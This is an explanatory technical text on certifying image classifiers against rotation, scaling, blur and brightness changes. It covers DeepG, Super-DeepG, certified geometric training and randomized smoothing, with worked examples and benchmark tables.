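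Their system, DeepG, fits the lines in three steps. It first samples parameter values from the range and computes the pixel's true value at each. It then uses linear programming to find the line below all the sampled values that is closest to them on average. It finds the upper line the same way.

The paper works through one pixel of a handwritten digit for angles φ between 0 and 45 degrees, measured in radians. The samples are:

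| φ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

The best lower line is 1.07 − 0.90φ, which touches the samples at 0.1 and 0.7. It is not yet a valid bound because it gives 1.07 at φ = 0, and no pixel value exceeds 1.

The second step bounds how far the line can rise above the curve between the samples. Let f(φ) be the line minus the curve, so that a positive value is a violation. DeepG computes a Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how steeply f can rise or fall. On a part of the range with width w, f can therefore exceed its value at the midpoint by at most L × w/2. If L = 2, this allowance is 0.79 for the whole range of 45 degrees (0.79 radians), but only about 0.012 for each part if the range is split into 64 equal parts.

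DeepG uses branch and bound instead of dividing the range evenly. It keeps a list of parts of the range, each with an upper bound on the violation inside it, and always splits the part with the highest bound. It drops a part once its bound is at most the largest violation found so far plus a chosen tolerance. In the example, a search with a tolerance of 0.02 showed that the violation is at most 0.10.

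The last step shifts the line down by that amount. The result, 0.97 − 0.90φ, lies below the pixel value at every angle in the range, including those DeepG never sampled. The method's soundness therefore depends entirely on L. DeepG could produce a false certificate if L is too small, whereas poorly chosen samples only make the bounds looser.

L must also hold at the corners, where the curve has no slope. Batten and colleagues prove that the steepest slope over all the other points is enough. For each group of four pixels that the source position can reach, the calculation bounds the slope of the interpolation and combines this bound with the speed of the source position. That speed grows with the distance from the centre, so L is large for pixels near the edge.

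Balunović and colleagues also tested how the number of samples and the tolerance affect the fit, using rotations of up to 2 degrees together with scaling of up to 5%. With 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1, they certified 54.8% of the images. A tolerance of 0.01 raised this to 96.5% and hardly changed the running time, which was 1.2 seconds for the bounds. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, the bounds took 46 seconds and the share of images certified rose only to 98.2%.

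For the main experiments, they passed the lines to DeepPoly, a verifier based on linear relaxation. The table gives some 2019 results for small convolutional networks trained on transformed images and against pixel attacks.

| Dataset and range | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30 degrees | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, translation up to 2 pixels each way | 0% | 77.0% |
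| Fashion-MNIST, scaling up to 20% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10 degrees | 28.4% | 87.8% |

All ranges run in both directions, so the first is −30 to 30 degrees. The percentages are shares of the images the network classified correctly, so they are higher than certified accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network in the last row had an ordinary accuracy of 71.2%.

On a larger CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons, the verifier certified 91.1% of the images for rotations of up to 2 degrees using DeepG's lines, but only 1.3% using intervals. Computing the lines took about 25 seconds per image, and verification took 528 seconds.

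### Two segments on each side

In 2024, Batten and colleagues replaced each line with two segments. The lower bound is the higher of two lines and the upper bound is the lower of two, so the enclosure stays convex.

Finding the best pair of lines at once is hard because the point where they should meet depends on the lines. The method therefore first fits a single line on the other side of the curve and splits the range at the sample farthest from that line. A separate linear program then fits a line to each part. Each line must bound the curve at the samples of the whole range, not just those in its own part, since otherwise it could cut through the curve elsewhere. The method corrects violations as in DeepG.

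The advantage of two segments over a single line kept growing with the rotation angle up to 15 degrees. For scaling, it was greatest at a magnification of about 1.25 and then shrank. Two segments fit a curve with a single sharp corner very well, but on a curve that rises and falls many times they become nearly parallel and fit little better than one line.

To measure the effect on certificates, Batten and colleagues used 50 MNIST images and gave the verifier the whole range at once, with a limit of 30 minutes. The verifier was VENUS, a complete one based on mixed-integer programming (optimization in which some variables may take only whole-number values). A small convolutional network gave these results:

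| Change | Certified with one line per side | Certified with two segments |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10 degrees | 20% | 48% |
| Shearing, 0.2 | 18% | 50% |
| Scaling, 1.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Translation, 0.15 | 0% | 32% |

The average time per query also fell, from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds for rotation. The extra segments make each query larger, but the tighter bounds let the verifier finish sooner.

On a network with only two layers, the two enclosures gave almost equal results. With single lines, VENUS certified 20% of the images against shearing and reported counterexamples for the other 80%. With two segments, it certified 26%. Since both enclosures are sound, the counterexamples it reported with single lines for three of the 50 images cannot have been sheared versions of the photograph. Counterexamples for a six-layer network may not be real rotations either. Two segments raised the share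 of images with counterexamples to rotation from 12% to 32%, but the additional ones show only that the network fails somewhere in the enclosure, and someone would have to check each against a real rotation.

Batten and colleagues also repeated two of DeepG's benchmarks with the range split into pieces. On MNIST with rotations of up to 30 degrees, DeepG had certified 87.8% of the images. Single lines with VENUS certified 90.8%, and two segments certified 92.9%. On CIFAR-10 with rotation of up to 2 degrees and shearing of up to 2%, the corresponding figures were 54.2%, 65.0% and 66.0%.

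Most of the CIFAR-10 gain therefore comes from the stronger verifier, as Batten and colleagues say, and only one percentage point from the second segment. The comparison is also approximate, because the three percentages probably do not describe the same images. DeepG was evaluated on 100 test images, and no set of 100 or fewer can yield all three. On MNIST the differences are only a few digits, with 86, 89 and 91 certified out of the 98 classified correctly.

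### Splitting the range

The second segment made little difference in those benchmarks because the ranges were already split. Over a few degrees, most pixel curves are close to straight, and one line on each side encloses them almost as well as two.

Splitting the range also reduces the problem with averages that limits single-pass proofs for colour. An enclosure of the whole range contains the average of a digit rotated by −30 degrees and the same digit rotated by 30 degrees. If the network misclassifies that average, the proof fails, however many segments the enclosure has. After splitting, the enclosure of each piece contains only averages of nearly identical images.

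For the MNIST benchmark, the rotation range is usually divided into ten pieces. Batten and colleagues describe these as 3 degrees wide, which gives 30 degrees in total. But the range in DeepG's table runs from −30 to 30 degrees, so ten equal pieces would each be 6 degrees wide. An image is certified only if the proof succeeds for all ten pieces.

Batten and colleagues considered finer splitting too slow, since each piece needs its own lines and its own run of the verifier. This was reasonable, as their verifier could take minutes per run. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, instead split more finely and made each piece quick to process. Their tool, Super-DeepG, uses a graphics processor to compute the same kind of lines as DeepG.

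Two changes made this possible. First, Super-DeepG finds the best line without linear programming. That line always touches some of the samples, as 1.07 − 0.90φ does at 0.1 and 0.7, so Super-DeepG can try every candidate that passes through a sample, for all pixels in parallel. Ten samples were enough. Second, it bounds the violation using an even grid instead of branch and bound. To guarantee a tolerance ε on a range of width W, the grid needs at least L × W/(2ε) cells. On MNIST the largest value of L was 29 per radian, so a pixel could change by about half the full brightness scale within one degree.

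The table compares results on MNIST for rotations between −30 and 30 degrees. The DeepG time comes from a rerun by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues on an ordinary processor.

| Method | Pieces | Enclosure | Certified, of 98 images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG (2019) | 10 | one line per side | 86 | 48.4 |
| Batten and colleagues (2024) | 10 | one line per side | 89 | 37.9 |
| Batten and colleagues (2024) | 10 | two segments per side | 91 | 28.3 |
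| Super-DeepG (2026) | 10 | one line per side | 86 | 1.1 |
| Super-DeepG (2026) | 60 | one line per side | 98 | 0.4 |

With pieces of 1 degree, the tool certified all 98 images that the network classified correctly. DeepG also certified 98 images with 60 pieces, but it took 211 seconds per image. DeepG's linear bounds from 2019 were therefore already tight enough for this benchmark, and earlier results were lower because using more pieces took too long. The new formulas account for only part of the more than 500-fold speed-up, which also includes the move from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor.

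The two Super-DeepG runs in the table also used different settings. With ten pieces, the tool fitted its lines to 1,000 samples and used a grid of 14,500 cells, while with 60 pieces it used 10 samples and 250 cells. When Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues repeated the ten-piece run with only 10 samples, it took 0.13 seconds and still certified 86 images.

On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees split into 1-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified 65 of 100 images in 1.9 seconds each. The network classified 74 of the 100 correctly. Interval bounds are fast enough to compute to be useful in training, but on this network they certified only 23 images, even with a million pieces.

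TinyImageNet, with 200 classes, remains much harder. The tool was tested on a network that had not been trained for geometric robustness and that classified 59 of 100 unchanged images correctly. It certified 18 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, 36 for scaling of up to 2% and 48 for shearing of up to 2%. For rotation, it had to split the range of angles into 500 pieces, each 0.02 degrees wide.

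All of these ranges have one parameter. Dividing each of d parameters into n parts gives n^d boxes. For translations of up to one pixel in both directions, Super-DeepG used 100 boxes, each 0.2 pixels on a side, and took 1.3 seconds to certify an MNIST image. Four parameters with 60 parts each would give almost 13 million boxes. At the speed of the MNIST rotation runs, certifying one image would take 24 hours.

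Each box would also take longer, because the grid that bounds the violation grows in the same way. With 250 cells per parameter, the grid has 62,500 cells for two parameters and almost 4 billion for four.

In the 2019 results, DeepG certified 34% of the MNIST images against a combination of scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness changes. An attack that tried 100 random parameter choices per image did not fool the network on any image, so the remaining 66% are undecided. Settling them by finer splitting takes a lot of computation with four parameters. Tighter enclosures such as those of Batten and colleagues are likely to matter more here than they do for a single angle, although their published tests with two segments involve at most two parameters.

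The same method of fitting lines, bounding the violation and shifting the lines also works for perspective changes caused by camera movement, but with a different formula for the source position.

### Searching the parameters directly

Since there are so few parameters, one could also skip the enclosure and search the parameter range for the smallest margin. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) presents GeoRobust, a tool for this search. It relies on the margin changing at a limited rate as the parameters vary. This holds if the network's output changes at a limited rate as its input varies, because a transformed image with bilinear interpolation also changes at a limited rate with each parameter.

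GeoRobust runs the network at the centre of a box of parameters, divides the box and continues with the parts most likely to contain the minimum. The search needs no bounds on the layers, so the network can be large and its internals unknown. It also needs no Lipschitz constant, which makes it practical, but a guarantee for the angles between the tested ones requires a valid constant, as DeepG's correction does.

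Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, handle several parameters by searching along a Hilbert curve, which passes arbitrarily close to every point in the parameter box. The search therefore has only one variable. Their tool, H²V, estimates how fast the margin can change along the curve and refines the estimate as it proceeds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the search could in theory settle on a local minimum and so report a network as robust when it is not. A robust result from H²V is therefore strong test evidence, but not a sound certificate.

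### When every pixel moves separately

Rotation and scaling move all pixels according to one rule, but heat haze or an uneven lens can shift neighbouring parts of a picture in different directions. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2021) covers these changes too by giving each pixel its own displacement of up to δ pixels. A 28x28 image then has 1,568 parameters, two per pixel, which is too many for splitting the range to be feasible.

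The bounds for a single pixel are nevertheless easy to compute. Within one group of four pixels, the interpolated value has the form A + Bs + Ct + Dst, where s and t are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the source position. If the displacement is limited separately in each direction, the lowest and highest values occur at corners of the region the source position can reach. Checking those corners gives an exact interval for each pixel of a greyscale image.

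Without a further condition, the set includes pictures that look broken up because neighbouring pixels have moved in opposite directions. Ruoss and colleagues therefore require the displacements of neighbouring pixels to differ by at most γ. To let the verifier use this smoothness condition, the method encloses each pixel value between two planes that depend on the pixel's displacement, and adds the condition as linear inequalities. Intervals would not be enough, because they contain no displacements.

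In a small example from the paper, a proof succeeds if 0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v is always positive, where v and w are the horizontal displacements of two neighbouring pixels, each between −0.5 and 0.5. If v and w vary independently, the minimum is −0.125 and the proof fails. If they differ by at most 0.25, the minimum is 0.0625 and the proof succeeds.

On 100 MNIST images with δ = 0.4, the smoothness condition with γ = 0.001 raised the share that DeepPoly certified from 6% to 77% for one small network. With a slower verifier based on mixed-integer programming, the share rose from 89% to 99%. For another network without the condition, the slower verifier certified 91% of the images at δ = 0.3, 50% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.9.

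These displacements are small compared with ordinary rotations. Turning an MNIST digit by 5 degrees moves the pixels in the middle of each edge by about 1.2 pixels. A certificate for δ = 0.5 without the smoothness condition covers rotations of up to about 2 degrees. With γ = 0.01 it covers little more than half a degree, because in a rotated image the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by sin θ. Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialized methods such as DeepG when rotation is the only concern. They also suggest using their pixel intervals inside DeepG to certify images that are first deformed and then rotated.

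## Training networks for certified geometric robustness

Certified training changes the network so that even loose bounds are enough to prove robustness, whereas DeepG and its successors tighten the input bounds for a finished network. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel et al., 2022) introduced such training for rotation, scaling and similar changes, called Certified Geometric Training (CGT).

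### Robust but not certifiable

Balunović and colleagues trained an MNIST network on transformed images with added pixel attacks, and Yang and colleagues trained one with the same layers using CGT. A verifier that splits the rotations between -30 and 30 degrees into 0.25-degree pieces and uses interval bounds certifies 94.2% of the test images for the CGT network, but none of the first 100 for the other network.

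Yet the other network is not fragile, since Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues certified 98 of those 100 images with Super-DeepG in 2026.

The two networks differ in how fast intervals widen from layer to layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for one layer. If every input lies within r of the middle of its interval, each output lies within r times the sum of the absolute values of its weights of the middle of its own interval. Because the rule ignores the weights' signs, errors that would cancel in the real network add up in the bounds.

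Suppose a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One network returns the value unchanged. Another multiplies it by 10 in one neuron and by 9 in a second, then subtracts the second from the first. Both return the pixel's value, so any attack has the same effect on both. But interval arithmetic bounds the two neurons by 4 to 6 and 3.6 to 5.4, and their difference by -1.4 to 2.4, which is 19 times as wide as the true range. If the next layer repeats the pattern with ReLU neurons, the bounds widen to -21.6 to 24.

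Whether a verifier can certify a network depends on the network's weights as well as the function they compute, whereas test results depend only on the function.

Splitting the range into narrower pieces shrinks the input intervals, but this helped the pixel-attack network only up to a point. Interval bounds certified 58 of the 100 images with pieces of 0.025 degrees, 70 with pieces of 0.0025 degrees, and still 70 with pieces of 0.00025 degrees. In exact arithmetic, the bounds would approach the true scores as the pieces narrowed, so the plateau probably has another cause, such as rounding. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues do not identify the cause.

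### Bounding whole batches of images

Training with bounds requires computing new bounds for every batch of images. In 2022, the interval algorithm from Semantify-NN took 33 seconds to bound one rotation range for a batch of 256 MNIST digits. The Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), which Yang and colleagues built for CGT, took 0.0029 seconds on a graphics processor. FGV was still 135 times as fast as the older algorithm when it ran on an ordinary processor and handled one image at a time.

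The source position of each pixel and the interpolation weights depend on the angle and the image size, but not on the pixel values. FGV is fast because it computes them once for each piece of the parameter range and reuses them for every image in the batch.

For each position in the new image, FGV computes an interval for the source position, then an interval for the weight each original pixel can have in the new pixel's value. Computing every weight is wasteful because typically more than 99% of them are zero, but a graphics processor can compute them all in parallel. FGV keeps the nonzero weights, multiplies them by the pixel values and adds up the products.

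Yang and colleagues work through an example of a 3x3 image scaled by up to 2% in either direction. The top left pixel has the value 0.55, its two neighbours have 0.50 and 0.53, and the centre has 0.49. After scaling, the top left pixel's value is a weighted sum of these four, with a weight of 0.96 to 1 on its original value, 0 to 0.02 on each neighbour, and at most 0.0004 on the centre. Bounding each weight separately puts the new value between 0.53 and 0.57. The true value never exceeds 0.55, because the four weights cannot all be at their highest at once.

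FGV then propagates these pixel ranges through the network using ordinary interval arithmetic. Each piece takes little time, so FGV can use many of them. For CIFAR-10 and rotations of up to 10 degrees, it used 100,000 pieces of 0.0002 degrees each and took 0.47 seconds per image.

### How the bounds enter the loss

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are. Adversarial training computes the loss on the worst image that an attack finds, so it may underestimate the worst-case loss. Certified training instead uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

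CGT computes this bound from the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible scores of all others. Suppose there are two classes, and the score lies between 2 and 5 for the correct class and between 1 and 3 for the other. The worst-case scores are then 2 and 3, which give a cross-entropy loss (the usual classification loss) of 1.31. If training narrows the intervals to 3 to 4 and 1.5 to 2.5, the loss falls to 0.47, even though their midpoints haven't changed. Training therefore favours weights that keep the intervals narrow.

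Ideally, the loss would average this quantity over all pieces of the parameter range, but that would take too long. CGT instead draws one value κ at random from the whole range for each batch and bounds only a small piece around it, from κ − ν to κ + ν. With y as the correct class and w as a weight between 0 and 1, the loss is

w × loss(f(T(x, κ)), y) + (1 − w) × loss(worst-case scores on the piece, y).

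Over many batches, the random pieces cover the range. This alone does not guarantee robustness, so the verifier still has to check every piece after training.

The random angles span the full range from the start, and only the pieces around them widen. On MNIST, the network first trained for 15 epochs (passes through the training images) without bounds. Over the next 50 epochs, the pieces for rotation grew from zero to 0.5 degrees wide, while w fell from 1 to 0.5. Yang and colleagues did this so that training would converge. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the same difficulty for ℓ∞ balls, where the first interval-based method had to enlarge the ball over hundreds of epochs to keep training stable.

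To choose the final width of the pieces, Yang and colleagues converted candidate widths into pixel ranges and looked for those whose widest pixel range was close to the radii common in ℓ∞ training. The conversion takes less than a minute and requires no training, though they sometimes had to reduce the width further after a trial run.

### Results on classifiers

Yang and colleagues used the network designs from the DeepG experiments. The table, current as of 2022, compares DeepG on networks trained with pixel attacks and transformed images against FGV on networks trained with CGT. All ranges run in both directions.

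| Dataset and range | Clean accuracy, pixel attacks | Certified with DeepG | Clean accuracy, CGT | Certified with FGV | Speed-up per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30 degrees | 99.1% | 86.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 42,623 |
| MNIST, translation 2 pixels each way | 99.1% | 77.0% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 40,949 |
| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5 degrees, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 99.3% | 34.0% | 99.1% | 92.6% | 32,563 |
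| CIFAR-10, rotation 10 degrees | 71.2% | 65.0% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 168 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2 degrees, shearing 2% | 68.5% | 39.0% | 70.1% | 51.0% | 72 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1%, rotation 1 degree, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 73.2% | 43.0% | 71.3% | 42.3% | 60 |

The certified shares are certified accuracies, measured on 100 images for DeepG and 10,000 for FGV. On DeepG's 100 images, FGV certified 65% for the CIFAR-10 rotation and 49% for the last row. The speed-ups are also partly due to hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

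The four-parameter MNIST row is the case where DeepG left 66% of the images undecided. Retraining raised certified accuracy to 92.6% without finer bounds, but it produced a different network, so the new proofs don't apply to the original one.

CGT also extended deterministic certificates to Tiny ImageNet, where the larger of two networks reached 17.4% certified accuracy for rotations up to 5 degrees. Its accuracy on unchanged images was only 32.2%.

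### A network that steers a car

Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the Udacity driving dataset, which pairs road images with steering angles. The network takes a colour image of 66 by 200 pixels and returns one angle, which they bounded for all image rotations between -2 and 2 degrees.

A steering network predicts an angle instead of a class, so the loss uses both ends of the certified interval. CGT averages the squared distances of the lower and upper bounds from the true steering angle, and mixes this with the ordinary squared error at a random rotation. The loss is lowest when both bounds equal the true angle. During training, the pieces of the rotation range grew to 0.004 degrees. For certification, FGV divided the range into 4,000 pieces of 0.001 degrees, bounded the steering angle on each, and took the smallest interval containing all the resulting bounds.

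For comparison, they trained two networks on rotated images without bounds. One used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting.

| Training (2022) | Mean error | Certified mean error | Average width of certified interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated images | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| Rotated images and dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

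The certified mean error is the average distance from the true angle to the lower or upper bound, whichever is farther. The first network's 180-degree interval allows any steering angle from -90 to 90 degrees, so the certificate is useless. The network may still steer steadily when the image rotates.

With CGT, the proven interval was 5.43 degrees wide on average and took 0.11 seconds per image to compute. Training with CGT also gave a lower ordinary error than training on rotated images alone, which Yang and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. Dropout reduced the error more than CGT did, but they did not report results for a network trained with both.

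The widths and errors are averages over the test images, so a particular image may have a much wider interval. An error of 8 degrees could also matter a great deal on the road.

### Augmentation and ℓ∞ training

Data augmentation, or training on randomly transformed images, is the usual way to make a network tolerate rotation. It also prepares networks for randomized smoothing, where they must classify randomly transformed copies of an image. Yang and colleagues compared data augmentation with CGT, adversarial training and certified ℓ∞ training. They started from transformed images in every case and certified the networks with FGV.

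| Training (2022) | MNIST translation: clean | MNIST translation: certified | CIFAR-10 rotation: clean | CIFAR-10 rotation: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 99.4% | 0% | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| Augmentation and pixel attacks | 99.4% | 0% | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| Augmentation and certified ℓ∞ training | 98.5% | 82.6% | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| CGT | 99.2% | 89.8% | 80.5% | 63.2% |

The zeros show how loose the interval bounds are on these networks and are not evidence of poor robustness.

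Certified ℓ∞ training produces networks that interval bounds can handle, but it trains them against a set of perturbations that doesn't match those from geometric changes. The MNIST ball allowed every pixel a range of 0.2. In the pieces used to train CGT against translation, the average pixel range was 0.041 and the widest pixel range averaged 0.334. The ball was therefore too wide for most pixels and too narrow for a few.

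On CIFAR-10, the ball was about 60 times as wide as the average pixel range in CGT's rotation pieces. A smaller ball might have preserved more accuracy and narrowed the gap to CGT, but the comparison used only one ball size per dataset.

Training against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations may carry over somewhat better to geometric changes. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) trained networks this way in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*. They reported gains in certified robustness to geometric changes not included in training of up to 6.8% on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.6% on MNIST.

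### The cost in clean accuracy

Compared with plain augmentation, CGT reduced clean accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on the MNIST benchmark and 3.2 points on CIFAR-10, while certified ℓ∞ training reduced it by 0.9 and 21.5 points, respectively.

The width of the training pieces controls the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. For CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 2 degrees and shearing of up to 2%, the narrowest setting gave 73.5% clean and 45.6% certified accuracy. The wider setting used for the main results gave 70.1% and 51.0%. Widening the pieces further eventually lowered both, to 66.6% and 50.8%, because a misclassified image cannot count as certified. On Tiny ImageNet with scaling, going from the narrowest to the widest setting raised certified accuracy from 9.4% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 28.5% to 25.2%.

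Low clean accuracy is still the main weakness of certified training against ℓ∞ balls. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos wrote in 2026 that certified networks generally do far worse on clean images than conventional ones. They also found that many published methods had been poorly tuned and that comparing one setting per method can give a misleading ranking, so they recommend comparing the whole curve of attainable clean and certified accuracies. Yang and colleagues tested five widths on two benchmarks, which gives a small part of that curve for CGT but not for competing methods.

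### Little new training since 2022

Little research on certified training against geometric transformations appeared in 2025 and 2026, and CGT still seems to be the main method that includes bounds on rotation or scaling in the loss. Related methods train a robot policy on sets of inputs, or train classifiers on image changes learned from data. Yang and colleagues suggested using their loss for blur and colour changes but did not test this.

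Most recent work on geometric certificates improves the bounds rather than the training. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) combines DeepG's pixel bounds with existing bound propagation tools. Durand and colleagues extended pixel bounds to camera movement and reported systematic weaknesses in existing benchmark networks. Earlier, Batten and colleagues chose to work on networks without special training, which they consider the harder and more general case.

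Better bounds have weakened part of the argument for CGT. Yang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that training networks for certifiability and verifying them with fast, loose bounds worked better than using precise bounds on other networks. The table compares their larger Tiny ImageNet network with the one that Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues certified in 2026, which had no geometric training.

| Range | CGT and FGV, 2022: clean | CGT and FGV, 2022: certified | No geometric training and Super-DeepG, 2026: clean | No geometric training and Super-DeepG, 2026: certified |
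|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation 5 degrees | 32.2% | 17.4% | 59% | 18% |
| Scaling 2% | 33.1% | 21.3% | 59% | 36% |
| Shearing 2% | 35.5% | 25.7% | 59% | 48% |

The 2026 figures cover only 100 images, and the networks differ in more than their geometric training, so the small difference for rotation is not evidence that geometric training has an effect. The differences for scaling and shearing are too large for sample size alone to explain.

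For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, the two approaches each certified 65 of the same 100 images, but the CGT network was about nine percentage points more accurate on the full test set. CGT networks can also be much faster to certify. On the same graphics processor, FGV took 0.002 seconds per MNIST image for rotations of up to 30 degrees, while Super-DeepG took 0.4 seconds on the network trained with pixel attacks.

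Combining CGT with tighter bounds might give better results than either alone. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues ran Super-DeepG on CGT networks, but they chose the width of the pieces so that its certified accuracy matched FGV's, and compared running times. Those runs do not show how many more images Super-DeepG could certify on the same networks with narrower pieces.

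## Random smoothing when transformations combine exactly

Randomized smoothing does not require bounds on the network's layers, but with pixel noise it covers only very slight brightness changes. TSS, a framework by Li and colleagues, therefore makes copies of the image with random brightness shifts or random blur widths, classifies each copy with the base network, and takes the most common label. The size of the majority determines the certified range of shifts or widths.

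### Voting over brightness shifts

Suppose the random shift ε follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, and the base network is right on at least 90% of the draws. An attacker brightens the photograph x by α before the classifier adds ε, so the network receives x + α + ε. This is equivalent to drawing the random shifts for the original photograph from a normal distribution with mean α instead of 0.

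Some total shifts lead the network to the right answer and others do not, and the attacker cannot change which ones do. The right ones have a probability of at least 0.9 under the curve centred on 0. For a positive α, the worst case is a network that is right for every shift below some threshold and wrong for every shift above it. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests, proves that no other arrangement is worse. The threshold is

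0.3 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.3 × 1.28 = 0.38.

After the attack, the total shift stays below the threshold with probability Φ((0.38 − α)/0.3). This probability is 73% at α = 0.2 and falls to 50% at α = 0.38, so the majority stays the same for any shift smaller than 0.38 in either direction.

The formula is the same as for pixel noise, but it measures distance in the parameter, so the number of pixels no longer matters. At 224x224 pixels, a brightness shift of 0.38 has an ℓ2 length of almost 150.

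### Resolvable transformations

The argument relied on the fact that adding brightness α and then ε is the same as adding α + ε once. Without such a rule, the attacked copies could be images that no random shift of the original produces, so the votes on the original would give no information about them.

Li and colleagues call a transformation T resolvable if applying it twice equals applying it once with suitably combined parameters:

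T(T(x, α), β) = T(x, γ(α, β)) for every image x.

The function γ depends only on the parameters. For a fixed α, it must be smooth and one-to-one in β, so that the distribution of the combined parameter can be derived from that of the noise. The transformation is additive if γ(α, β) = α + β. Rotation of a pixel image is not resolvable because each rotation resamples the image, so two rotations of 15 degrees give a slightly different result from one rotation of 30 degrees.

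An additive transformation can have several parameters, each with its own independent Gaussian noise. If p is a lower bound on the probability of the top class, the vote is constant for all changes α with

√(Σ (αᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p).

### Blur and one-sided noise

Gaussian blur is additive if its parameter is the variance v, the square of the width. A blur of width 3 followed by one of width 4 equals a single blur of width 5, since 9 + 16 = 25.

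The variance v cannot be negative, so TSS draws it from an exponential distribution with rate λ instead of a Gaussian. The density is λ × e^(−λv) for v ≥ 0, and the mean is 1/λ.

If an attacker first blurs the photograph with variance a, the total variance is never below a. Above a, its density is e^(λa) times the original density. The network is wrong on at most a share 1 − p of the original draws. In the worst case, all these errors lie above a, and the attack raises their probability to (1 − p) × e^(λa). The majority survives as long as this value stays below one half, which gives the certificate

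a < −ln(2 − 2p)/λ.

For p = 0.9 and λ = 1, the limit is ln 5, or 1.61, because multiplying an error probability of 0.1 by 5 gives one half. The certificate therefore covers blur widths up to 1.27 pixels.

One-sided noise suits blur because an attacker can only increase the blur's variance. A two-sided certificate would cover negative changes equally, although they cannot occur. The table gives the largest certified change for noise of variance 1, calculated from the formulas of Li and colleagues. The folded Gaussian is the absolute value of Gaussian noise.

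| Noise | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Uniform | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| Folded Gaussian | 1.61 | 3.15 |
| Exponential | 1.61 | 3.91 |

The comparison assumes the network reaches the same p under each kind of noise, which a real network may not do. In the 2021 experiments, exponential noise still gave the largest average certified blur on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Contrast, brightness and longer combinations

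A contrast change multiplies every pixel by a factor e^k. Applying two such changes adds the exponents, so contrast alone is additive in k. TSS combines it with brightness as e^k × (x + b). A change (k, b) followed by a change (k′, b′) gives

e^(k + k′) × (x + b + e^(−k) × b′).

The result has the same form, so the combination is resolvable. It is not additive, because the attacker's contrast change rescales the brightness noise that follows. At k = −0.2, this raises the effective standard deviation of the brightness noise from 0.4 to 0.49.

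To handle this, Li and colleagues first compute how far the vote share can fall when the noise is rescaled, then apply the Gaussian condition to the shift. Suppose both noises have a standard deviation of 0.4 and p is 0.95. The guaranteed share falls to 0.891 for k = −0.2 and to 0.939 for k = 0.2. The Gaussian condition then certifies brightness shifts of up to 0.45 together with all contrast factors between 0.82 and 1.22. Without contrast changes, the brightness limit would be 0.66. Only the largest brightness shift at the two extreme contrast values needs checking, because the condition gets harder to meet as either change grows.

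In 2021, the method certified 82.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images and 61.4% of the ImageNet test images for changes of up to 40% in both contrast and brightness. DeepG's linear bounds, with 1,000 seconds per image, certified no CIFAR-10 images even for changes of up to 30%.

Blur, brightness, contrast and translation are still resolvable when combined. Blur first reduces the majority, and what remains has to cover the parameters with Gaussian noise. With p = 0.95 and λ = 0.1, blur variances of up to 10 can raise the error share from 5% to 13.6%. If contrast stays fixed, this leaves 1.10 standard deviations for brightness and translation together, compared with 1.64 without blur. TSS certified 32.8% of the ImageNet images for blur variances of up to 10, translations of up to 10 pixels and changes of up to 20% in contrast and brightness.

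### Clipping, rounding and borders

These certificates are only as exact as the rule for combining parameters, and ordinary image software breaks that rule in several ways.

Clipping is the most obvious reason that brightness changes may not combine exactly. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.9 and the attacker adds 0.3. If the image file stores at most 1, the pixel becomes 1, and a random shift of −0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. Clipping after the last shift is not a problem, because it can be treated as part of the base network. Semantify-NN includes clipping, but Li and colleagues leave it out of their brightness and contrast changes, so their certificate does not cover an overexposed photograph in which bright areas have turned uniformly white.

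Rounding to the 256 levels of a standard image file causes a smaller error. It changes each value by at most 0.002, but across the 150,528 values of a 224x224 image, these changes can have an ℓ2 norm as large as 0.76. A strict certificate for stored images would have to cover this error as well.

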